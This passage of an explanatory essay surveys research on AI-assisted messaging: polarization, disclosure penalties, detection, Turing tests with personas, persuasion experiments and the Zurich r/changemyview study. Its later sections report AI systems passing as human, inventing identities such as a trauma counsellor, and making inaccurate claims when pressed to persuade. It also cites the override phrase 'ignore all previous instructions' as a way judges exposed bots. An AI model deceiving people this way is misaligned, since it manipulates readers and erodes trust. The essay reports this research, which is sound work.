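xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

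Here λᵢ is how stubborn person i is, Wᵢⱼ is how much weight i gives to person j, and f is how the AI changes j's opinion before others see it. In the simplest version, the AI mixes the writer's opinion x with a fixed opinion ν, so that f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν, as though every user had an extra neighbour who never changed their mind.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9. One edit then moves a post from 0.50 to 0.53. If stubbornness is 0.2, the whole group eventually settles at about 0.59, almost three times the shift from a single edit. This happens because people who have moved a little write new posts, which the AI tilts again. If stubbornness is 0.8, the group barely reaches 0.51. The danger therefore depends heavily on how readily people change their minds. The equation also leaves out the direct effect on the writer that the autocomplete experiments found, so it may understate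 the total effect.

On a real forum, AI may push people apart instead of all in one direction. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative. The average shift was enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered, which reinforced agreement among allies more than it softened arguments between opponents.

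Meanwhile, the forum became more civil. Hostility fell even in comments that showed no sign of AI, which the researchers interpreted as a change in the forum's norms, though something unrelated to AI could also have caused it. The researchers had to infer AI use from features such as length and predictability, so their findings are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

### Friendlier conversations

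Experiments show that AI can make conversations friendlier. Smart replies are short, ready-made answers that an app offers to an incoming message. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Hohenstein and Jung that smart replies changed how people wrote to each other and increased their trust in their partners, possibly because the suggestions used more positive language. But Hohenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that people may judge a message less favourably when they believe AI helped with it, so some of the goodwill seems to depend on the partner not suspecting that AI was used.

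Longer suggestions can improve conversations between people who disagree about politics. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues (also summarised by Huq and colleagues), a model offered rephrasings that restated the other person's point, acknowledged it or made the message more polite. Partners rated the conversations higher and showed more democratic reciprocity, roughly a willingness to give opponents a fair hearing. Their policy positions did not systematically change, so the improvement didn't come from persuasion.

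Huq and colleagues then asked whether a better tone changes whom people choose to talk to. They put 711 Americans into small chat groups to discuss whichever of seven controversial topics divided them most. The groups talked for four rounds of three minutes, and after each round people could stay, switch groups or start a new one. Some sessions had no AI. In others, GPT-4o offered messages based only on the user's stance, with instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". A third set had "relational" assistance, which also took account of the other members' stances, acknowledged their points and looked for common ground.

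The researchers measured segregation by how closely opinions matched within each group, on a scale from −1 to 1. With relational assistance, segregation fell by 0.135 over the four rounds, significantly more than without AI. With self-centred assistance, segregation did not fall, and the average opinions of different groups moved further apart. Only about 6% of participants changed their stance at any point, so the groups became more mixed because people moved between them.

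Telling people to acknowledge others and find common ground made their messages slightly more positive but did not reduce segregation. This result comes from a later, separate experiment, so the comparison is less secure than it would have been with random assignment. Still, it suggests that people in a heated chat need help with wording. Participants sent 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them.

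The experiment probably makes relational assistance look a little better than it is, because the assistant it was compared with was told to be firm and avoid compromise. The setting was also unusual, since strangers in a half-hour chat can leave a group without consequences, whereas colleagues and relatives usually can't. Mixing is also not always good, because it can keep someone in contact with a harasser, as Huq and colleagues point out.

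### When a change of tone becomes manipulation

Whether an AI edit is manipulative depends more on what the recipient comes to believe than on whether the tool is kept secret, since an edit that only makes a message politer can be secret too. If a model removes an insult from a message about gun control, the recipient learns nothing false about the sender's position. If it adds "I understand why this worries you" for a sender who never read the other person's message, the recipient wrongly believes that the sender has listened. Argyle and colleagues' rephrasings could mislead recipients in the same way if the sender doesn't mean the acknowledgement.

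The writer can be manipulated too. Unlike someone who asks for a politer version of a message, a writer whose autocomplete favours a sponsor's view hasn't chosen the direction of the change. The comparison with the list of arguments suggests that part of the autocomplete's effect has little to do with how good the arguments are. A company that planted suggestions to get this effect would be manipulating its users, and a warning in small print wouldn't excuse it, since warnings helped so little.

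A harder case is steering writers towards a result that most people would welcome. In a study described in the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked*, people wrote evaluations with AI suggestions and offered a woman called Jennifer less money than a man. When the suggestions described her as analytical and confident, the salary gap largely disappeared. The tool changed the words that came to the evaluators as they wrote, without presenting an argument about discrimination. Even if the resulting salary is fair, this may be an unfair way to treat evaluators, and an employer who uses such a tool should tell them what it is for. If warnings reduce the tool's influence as little as they did with autocomplete, the employer could disclose its purpose and keep most of the benefit.

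## How recipients react to AI-written messages

In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, readers trusted writers more when the writers had help from AI, but the readers had no reason to suspect this help. People who know or suspect that a model helped with a message often think less of its sender. The practical effect depends on how often recipients suspect AI help and whether they are right.

### Can readers tell?

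For a long time, readers could not tell AI-written messages from human ones. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman showed 4,600 people short self-descriptions for job, dating and home-rental profiles, some written by people and others by language models of the time. Readers identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing at random.

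Most readers relied on the same misleading cues. For example, they took contractions, first-person pronouns and talk of family as signs of a human writer. When the researchers selected AI texts that had these cues, readers judged them to be human more often than texts that people had written.

People who often use ChatGPT for writing are far better at spotting AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had such people judge 300 articles, and the majority verdict of five readers was wrong about only one. But these readers were paid to look for signs of AI in whole articles, while someone reading a four-line text from a friend has much less to go on and usually isn't looking.

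Detection software has also improved. A typical detector is a model trained on examples of human and AI writing to estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a given text. Early detectors were unreliable and unfair. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven of them flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Two years later, Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors in either direction. Texts that combine human and AI writing are harder to classify, as Zhu and Molnar point out in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), and many AI-assisted messages are of this kind.

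If everybody used a detector on their mail, even a good one would lead them to accuse some innocent people. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written messages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and that one message in ten is AI-written. Out of 1,000 messages, it flags 90 AI-written ones and 9 human ones, so one flag in eleven is wrong. A teacher can follow up a flag by talking to the student about the essay, but asking a friend whether she really wrote her condolence letter could do more harm than any use of AI did. Watermarks, patterns that developers can hide in a model's output, may eventually make such checks more certain.

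### Why people rarely suspect AI

Most recipients never check whether AI wrote a message. In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email, which ChatGPT had written, was a thank-you from a close friend, an application from a nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst's job, or a colleague's feedback on a project.

The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email word by word, a second that a chatbot had generated all of it, and a third that either could be true. They told the fourth group nothing about AI, as in ordinary life. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into a single standardised score.

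Readers gave Alex a score of 0.39 when told that Alex had written the message without AI and −0.94 when told that Alex had used a chatbot, which is a very large difference. Readers who were told nothing gave 0.43, about the same as those told that no AI was involved. Readers who were told that it could be either gave 0.13.

From that last figure, the researchers worked out how likely these readers thought it was that AI had written the email. They treated the uncertain impression as a weighted average of the two certain ones:

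I(uncertain) = (1 − p) · I(human) + p · I(AI)

Here p is the probability that AI wrote the message. Even with a direct reminder, readers behaved as if p were about 19%. Yet 46% of the same people said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the past two weeks. They guessed that only 42% of Americans, and 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues, had ever done so.

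The researchers call this blissful ignorance, which may be a little harsh. Their 46% includes people who only had a message edited, whereas the experiment asked about a message that a chatbot wrote entirely and the sender left unchanged. In YouGov's poll, only about 6% of respondents had ever sent such a message. By that measure, a recipient who estimated one in five would be rather suspicious, and a reader who assumes that a friend wrote most of her own email will usually be right. Recipients are probably naive in overlooking partial help, which is much more common and which this experiment didn't test.

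Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the result held up in a second experiment seven months later. It used 654 new participants and less formal messages: texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, a dating profile and a social media post about an internship. People who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more suspicious than anyone else. The researchers add, in an article reproduced by Katie Couric Media as *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, that these frequent users were slightly more forgiving when they knew about the AI.

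This need not conflict with the skill of Russell and colleagues' practised readers, because the two studies measured different things. Frequent users can recognise AI writing when asked to, but it apparently doesn't occur to them to try when they open an email from a friend. The same gap appears in research by Zoe Purcell and colleagues, in which people expected others to use AI communication tools more than they would themselves (Setionago, 2026, *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*). They don't apply this general belief about other people to the message in front of them.

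Some recipients become suspicious. Salon's *You don’t need AI to write a love letter* (2026) describes Reddit users asking how to feel about a mother-in-law's suspiciously well-argued apology, or stilted wedding vows. Such posts can't show how common suspicion is, because people who noticed nothing have no reason to post. Molnar thinks high stakes or a bad experience may make people wary, as happened to university teachers after ChatGPT appeared, and is now testing this.

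### The replicant effect

Once people are thinking about AI, they can suspect the wrong senders. In 2019, Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues tested this with ten profiles of Airbnb hosts, each about 50 words long. In the first of three experiments, half of the participants watched a short video of a system that turned a host's Facebook page into a profile, and believed the system had written all ten. The other half believed the hosts had written them. Average trust in the hosts was 66.6 out of 100 in both groups.

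In the other two experiments, the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles and the hosts had written the rest. Participants now trusted a host less if the profile was labeled as AI-written, or if they merely suspected that it was. The researchers named this the replicant effect, after the androids that pass for human in *Blade Runner*.

People wrote all the profiles in these experiments. Participants largely agreed on which ones sounded like AI, so the same hosts repeatedly lost trust because they were wrongly suspected of using it. A writer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's would have the same problem today, now that people know they receive both human and AI messages.

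Suspicion can also carry over from one message to the next. Cao and Li studied this in *The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, October 2026). Lee's Korean article on such research, *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (2026), describes their two experiments. In one, 546 people played an instructor receiving a student's apology. In the other, 561 played a teacher receiving a letter of thanks. Most were Chinese students aged 18 to 24. The messages carried a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous sign or no sign.

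The clearer the sign of AI use, the less sincere the message seemed. These signs accounted for about 14% of the variation in perceived sincerity for apologies and 9% for thanks, which are substantial effects for this kind of experiment. Participants who first watched a 90-second video about AI in everyday conversation also doubted a message that showed no sign of AI. In the gratitude experiment, this doubt made them less willing to return the kindness. A student who wrote her own thank-you letter could therefore lose goodwill because her teacher had just seen a news item about chatbots.

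### What senders lose when AI use is known

In most experiments, recipients who know a message was written with AI trust the sender less or see the sender as less sincere. This effect is often called the disclosure penalty, and its size depends on the kind of message and how much the AI did.

Liu and colleagues reported an early experiment on email in 2022. According to Khadpe and colleagues' summary, people judged the senders of invitations and condolences less warm when the messages appeared AI-assisted. Participants trusted writers more when AI had helped with a personal email than with a transactional one, but most later work suggests the opposite.

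In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a text in favour of remote work by someone called JT, either as a social media post or as a work email. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated their trust in the post at 5.59 if JT had written it alone, 4.80 if AI had helped him refine it, and 4.15 if AI had written all of it. For the email, AI help made no reliable difference (5.38 against 5.53), but a fully AI-written email scored 4.11.

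The same people rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7 and predicted that a disclosure would barely change their opinion of a text. Their ratings of JT suggest otherwise, so a sender can't rely on people saying they wouldn't mind.

In both this study and Zhu and Molnar's, the researchers revealed the AI use, so the sender got no credit for admitting it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested disclosure by the user in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

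Trust in people who disclosed using AI fell even when they said that it had only proofread the work or that a human had checked the result. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who often used AI themselves also lost trust in those who disclosed using it.

People judge the use of AI most harshly when the message is personal. Scott Claessens and colleagues asked nearly 4,000 people in the UK what they thought of someone who used ChatGPT for various tasks. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people judged the user most negatively for tasks such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows. One version of the study made the user as sympathetic as possible by having him take ideas and feedback from the AI, write the text himself and be open about how he had used it. An article from the University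 of Guelph explains that people still found him less moral, warm and authentic if the task was personal. They did not think less of him for using AI in the same way for computer code or a dinner recipe.

Labelling a message as AI-written can also cancel an advantage its wording would otherwise have. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI-written replies brought strangers closer than human replies did, but only when the AI's replies were labelled as human-written.

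### When the penalty disappears

AI labels don't always lower people's opinion of a text. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which 774 adults read a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written the texts, and a nutrition scientist had checked them. Half of the readers saw a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author. They rated the text about as trustworthy, interesting and understandable as the other half did.

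Many readers missed the sentence disclosing AI authorship. Afterwards, 59% of those shown the labelled version said that it named no source. This weakens the study as evidence that people don't care about AI authorship, since most of the labelled group didn't know about it. Those who did notice were somewhat less willing to share the information. When participants summarised the text in a WhatsApp message to a friend, only 17 out of 569 mentioned AI, so the disclosure was rarely passed on.

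News may be similar. Lee cites a review of 47 studies of AI labels on journalism. The ten studies that isolated the effect of disclosure found no consistent loss of trust. Readers of a nutrition text or a news report mainly want to know whether it is accurate, not how the author feels about them.

Limited AI help sometimes carries no penalty either. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (2023), Glikson and Asscher had people judge apologies made after a conflict at work. Using AI made an apology seem less authentic and made people less willing to forgive, and admitting to it didn't help. But neither effect appeared when the person apologising had used only one of three available tools. Zhu and Molnar describe this limited use as translation or grammar correction.

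This conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's finding about proofreading. The setting may explain the difference. In a multilingual workplace, colleagues can see why someone would need a translation and still attribute the regret to him. Clients who pay a professional for polished work, however, may expect him to polish it himself.

### Why an apology loses its value

Khadpe and colleagues offer an explanation for many of these results. A message is evidence about its sender, and AI weakens that evidence. An apology impresses people because someone who isn't sorry is less likely to make a good one. If a chatbot can write a good apology for anyone, that difference mostly disappears.

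Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

P(sincere | apology) = P(apology | sincere) · P(sincere) / [P(apology | sincere) · P(sincere) + P(apology | insincere) · P(insincere)]

Suppose, for illustration, that John's friend thinks he is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. She also believes that 80% of sincere people and 30% of insincere people would send a careful apology. When the apology arrives, her belief that he is sincere rises from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 73%.

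Now suppose that everyone has a chatbot to help, so that 90% of sincere people and 80% of insincere people would send a careful apology. The same text raises her belief that John is sincere only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. She has no new reason to think badly of him, but the apology is only weak evidence that he means it.

If she isn't sure whether he used AI, her belief falls between the two. At the 19% suspicion that Zhu and Molnar estimated, it would be about 69%. John therefore loses little of what he gained by apologising if she only vaguely suspects AI, but nearly all of it if the message is definitely labelled.

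The explanation also predicts that an unkind message should count less against its sender if AI helped write it. If John sends a harsh text blaming his friend for the failed event, the text is evidence that he is cold, but it is weaker evidence if AI wrote part of it, because some of the harshness may come from the model.

Khadpe and colleagues tested both predictions. In their first study, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' rule with even odds, using ratings in place of probabilities. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help to tell warm people from cold ones.

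Without a label, the apology scored 0.75 and the blame 0.39. Both scored 0.50 with the label, so the labelled apology was no longer a sign of warmth. The change for blame was small enough to be due to chance.

In the second study, 280 people rated how warm John seemed, from 1 to 7, after one of four messages:

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks the reader | 5.59 | 4.76 |
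| Apologises | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brags | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blames the reader | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly reduced the benefit of thanking and apologising. It didn't make John seem any colder when he bragged or blamed, which is hard to explain if people simply dislike AI users. The slight increases in warmth for bragging and blame fit the prediction, but with only about 35 readers in each group, they could easily be due to chance. AI therefore doesn't seem to add to the damage of an unkind message, but the evidence that it reduces the damage is still weak. A later University of Michigan study found a similar pattern, with people more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones (Dunn, 2026, *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*).

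The first Airbnb experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Earlier readers had found the hosts of half its profiles very trustworthy and the hosts of the other half untrustworthy. If AI makes a text weaker evidence, the two groups of hosts should have seemed more alike to participants who thought that AI had written everything. But these participants rated each profile almost the same as other participants did. Perhaps they assumed that the system was reporting true facts from the hosts' Facebook pages. Such facts are useful whoever puts them into words, whereas an apology contains few facts that the recipient doesn't already know.

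### Do people just think the sender is lazy or dishonest?

In the example, the friend's belief never falls below the 50% she started with, but some real readers think less of a sender for using AI. One of Zhu and Molnar's participants wrote that Alex seemed "lazy and insincere", and another would have been hurt that a friend hadn't taken the time to write.

Bayes' rule can represent this too. If 20% of sincere people and 40% of insincere people would have a chatbot write their apology, then learning that John did so lowers a reader's belief in his sincerity from 50% to 33%. These numbers are again invented. The effect depends on whether readers think uncaring people are more likely to use AI for such a message, or only that AI hides the difference between caring and uncaring people.

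Evidence is mixed on whether recipients see people who use AI to write messages as lazy. Khadpe and colleagues asked readers of labelled messages why the sender had used AI, and counted 145 reasons in their answers. Half (73) were that the sender needed help finding the words, 30 concerned the delicate subject, and 22 a lack of time. Only 11 concerned laziness and 9 a disregard for the reader. But in Claessens and colleagues' studies, which asked about laziness directly, people did rate AI users as lazier. People may agree that AI users are lazy when a questionnaire suggests it, even if laziness isn't the first reason they think of.

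Seeming lazy may also make a sender look less competent. In Khadpe and colleagues' study, the label lowered John's perceived competence from 4.70 to 4.09 on average across the four kinds of message, and "hard working" was one of the five traits in that measure. So readers may think him less diligent or less able with words without thinking him less kind.

In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, judgements of how much mental effort the sender had made and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings fully accounted for the penalty in a statistical analysis. This supports the idea that people treat effort as evidence, but it can't rule out that they are penalising laziness, because a lazy person also makes little effort. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing an AI-written apology with no apology. The AI-written apology should do worse if using AI is an insult,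 but not if it only weakens the evidence. None of these experiments included that comparison.

Dishonesty is easier to test, because disclosing the AI use should remove most of the penalty if recipients object mainly to being deceived. It didn't in Glikson and Asscher's work on apologies, in Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments, or in Claessens and colleagues' most sympathetic case. Secrecy still makes reactions worse. In Purcell and colleagues' first study, 477 British adults rated the acceptability of open AI use at 3.41 out of 5 and of secret use at 2.72. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use.

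For workplace tasks, Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower legitimacy, meaning that people are less likely to think someone is doing the job in the accepted way. When a professor uses AI for grading, students can't tell which decisions were the professor's or who is responsible for them. Glessmer (2025) quotes a finding from their paper that people trust a human who admits to using AI even less than an AI system that does the same task alone. Legitimacy would explain this finding, because it is at least clear who did the work when the AI system works alone. Warmth and effort do little to explain it.

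Recipients probably object to AI for different reasons depending on the task. With an apology or a thank-you, they mostly object to the lack of evidence of feeling and effort, and some are also offended. With grading or design, they object that a person was supposed to do the work. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. Objections to AI grading or design could well fade as accepted practice changes. But familiarity won't make an easily produced apology better evidence of feeling or effort, so the penalty for personal messages may last longer.

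### The sender's dilemma

A sender who has used AI can say so and lose some trust at once, or say nothing and risk losing more later. Let D be the trust lost by disclosing, E the trust lost through exposure, and q the chance of exposure. Considering only his own reputation, the sender does better by disclosing only if

q · E > D

Suppose a sender loses 18 points of trust by disclosing AI use, close to the losses in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, and 30 points by being exposed. The sender then does better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. The 30 is an assumption, but for a single message to a stranger, almost any realistic figure favors silence because recipients so rarely suspect AI use. Molnar told Dolan that people come across worse only if they admit to using AI, and questioned why they would.

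The risk of discovery adds up over a long relationship. If each AI-written message to a partner has a 2% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one of fifty will be is about 64%. Discovering one would also make the partner wonder about the other forty-nine. Not disclosing the use of AI is therefore much riskier for someone writing to his wife than for someone applying for a job.

The overall effect of these reactions is unfair. Recipients penalize senders who disclose that they used AI and credit those who don't with writing they didn't do. People who write without help gain nothing from it, since they can't easily prove it and recipients already assume that people write their own messages. Cao and Li's experiments suggest that unaided writers would be even worse off if recipients became generally suspicious.

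### Should people disclose AI use in private messages?

The main argument for a duty to disclose is that without it, recipients may form false beliefs about things that matter to them. When a friend reads a moving apology from John, she concludes that he thought about what he did and struggled to find the words, and she may forgive him because of that. If he spent ten seconds having AI write it, her forgiveness rests on a false belief, even if every sentence in the apology is true. Most people seem to share this concern, judging by how important Sahebi and colleagues' participants considered disclosure. A duty would also help people who can't or don't want to use AI, who now have to compete with polished messages that pass as unaided.

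But a label may also create a false belief. If the man with dyslexia labelled the letter he spent an evening on "written with the help of AI", readers would tend to assume he put less effort and feeling into it than he did. To correct that impression, he would have to explain his disability, which he may prefer to keep private. Someone writing in a second language has a similar problem. A labelling rule would penalize only people honest enough to follow it, and it would penalize those who need the help most heavily.

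A general duty to disclose AI help would also be hard to define and enforce. Nobody expects friends to disclose that they used a spellchecker, and there is no obvious point between correcting a comma and writing a complete draft at which disclosure should become necessary. Recipients can't reliably detect violations, and a false accusation could damage a friendship. Labels on every message might soon go unnoticed, as the one in the German study did, while labelling only some messages could make people suspicious of the rest, as happened with the Airbnb profiles. Disclosure laws mostly cover companies and public content, and extending them to private messages would be very intrusive and achieve little.

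A narrower moral duty is easier to defend. Senders should disclose AI use when the recipient is likely to rely on a false belief about who wrote the message and would reasonably mind that AI was used. On this view, nobody needs to mention that a model fixed the grammar in a thank-you note or drafted a request to move a meeting. Someone who has a chatbot write his wedding vows should tell his partner or write his own. A sender who is asked directly should tell the truth, because asking is the recipient's only practical way to find out.

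How John discloses it probably matters too, though the evidence is thin. A bare label leaves his friend guessing how much of the message is his, which is probably what she cares about. He could tell her, "I knew what I wanted to say but couldn't get the words right, so I had help." Claessens and colleagues' results suggest that such an explanation won't remove the penalty for using AI in a personal message. John could also ring her, which would give her some of the evidence that the text no longer provides.

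## How invented personas persuade and simulate public support

The trauma counsellor who argued on r/changemyview was an invented persona, so readers had nobody to ask whether the comments were sincere. Such a persona can influence readers in several ways at once. It passes for human, claims experience that gives its words weight, tailors its arguments to the reader, supplies more facts than most people could, and can appear under many names. Experiments since 2025 have separated some of these effects, and supplying facts seems to matter much more than tailoring arguments.

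### Passing as human

The clearest evidence that a persona can pass for a person comes from the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran the test with 284 students and online workers, who had five minutes for each pair of conversations.

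In some games, the model's instructions gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With that persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced the judges in 73% of games, so they picked it as the human far more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, it convinced them in only 36%, even though its instructions still told it to pass as human. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 38% to 56% with the persona. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, convinced them in 23%, so the judges weren't just guessing.

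A machine can seem more human than a person because judges compare both with their own idea of how people and chatbots write. The human players might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to sound like a slangy nineteen-year-old.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) repeated their five-minute test with fifteen-minute games. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of the longer games and Llama in 56%. Judges who frequently used chatbots did no better than others, unlike the frequent ChatGPT users who were very good at spotting AI-written articles. The persona probably removes much of the polished style that those readers had learned to recognise.

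Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked badly, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about both. Unfortunately, people normally make small talk with strangers and avoid typing nonsense to them because it is rude.

The result also seems to hold outside English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to identify GPT-5.2, because models see less Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They had the model write its own persona instructions. At the end of 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on wording were wrong more often than right, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as proof that the writer was human. The experiment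 had too few games to rule out a modest ability among Finns to tell the difference.

People recognise bots slightly better in some other settings. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier online game in which 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They recognised the bots 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy was higher with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time, and AI judges did worse on the same recordings.

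A persona that lasts longer than a single chat also has to stay consistent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, gave models character profiles of varying detail and had them take personality tests in character. More detailed profiles produced steadier and more distinctive personalities, and the differences between younger and older characters came closer to those in real populations. This suggests a detailed life story would help a persona avoid contradicting itself over months of posting. But the study compared test scores, and no human reader judged whether the characters were believable.

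### Facts do most of the persuading

An AI persona doesn't change anyone's mind just by passing for a person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes AI persuasive, using experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each person discussed a political issue with a model that argued for a set position. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of a control group.

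| What the researchers changed | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Having a reward model choose the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

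Telling the model to use facts made it more persuasive than any of seven other instructions did. Psychologists have recommended moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

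Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

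When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that lying isn't what persuades people. False claims more likely appear because a model pressed to produce twenty facts runs out of accurate ones. The person being persuaded usually can't tell. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had lied.

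That study also compared AI with skilled humans, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than they did. It also raised about three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, measured against a control group.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its replies to human length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

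This is a problem for anyone who wants a bot to pose as a person, because a forum user who replies instantly with 300 words of statistics will look like a machine. The slower AI seemed more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted version. A disguised bot therefore gives up much of what makes AI persuasive, although it can still argue about as well as a very good debater and hold thousands of conversations at once.

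### Tailoring arguments to the reader

Many warnings about AI persuasion concern microtargeting, or fitting a message to what the persuader knows about each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) did the most to support these warnings. In the study, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

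When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in an ordinary human debate. Equivalently, when GPT-4 and humans were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than humans, and having it did not detectably help humans.

The original article concluded that the personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive. That conclusion depends on comparing GPT-4 with and without the information, and the researchers had miscalculated that comparison. Their *Author Correction* (2026) puts the increase in odds at 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The experiment was too small to settle whether the information helped. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiment found a real benefit from personalisation, but of no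 more than one point with any method.

Six facts from a questionnaire describe a person poorly, so these studies don't show what a model could do with years of someone's private messages. But with only the information a stranger can easily get, microtargeting looks like a minor part of the problem.

### Does the false identity add anything?

The experiments so far suggest that a good argument works about as well when people know it comes from a machine. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' debates recognised GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time. Those who thought they were debating an AI moved towards their opponent's position more than those who thought they were debating a human. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have decided that such a well-argued case must come from one, in which case the belief didn't cause the agreement. Either way, the result suggests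 that an AI doesn't need to seem human to persuade people.

None of this tests an identity like the Zurich counsellor's. Anyone can offer reasons for or against school uniforms, and readers can weigh those reasons whoever gives them. But when someone writes "I have counselled abuse victims for years, and most of them don't want this", the claimed experience is almost all the evidence readers have. A false identity should therefore make a message most persuasive on questions where readers depend on testimony, such as what a treatment feels like or how the police behave in a particular neighbourhood.

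Posing as a human can help in other ways too. In Kleinert et al., AI replies brought strangers closer than human replies did, but only when they were labelled as human, so a persona that works through friendship probably does need to pass as a person. If a bot discloses what it is, forums that ban bots will remove it before anyone reads its posts. None of the persuasion experiments above sent the same arguments with and without an invented biography, which is the comparison needed to measure what the biography adds.

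### The Zurich experiment

The University of Zurich researchers came closest to testing invented identities in real life, and did so on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Over four months, their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, where a poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. This gave the researchers a measure of persuasion. For some comments, one model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and another used the guesses to tailor the reply.

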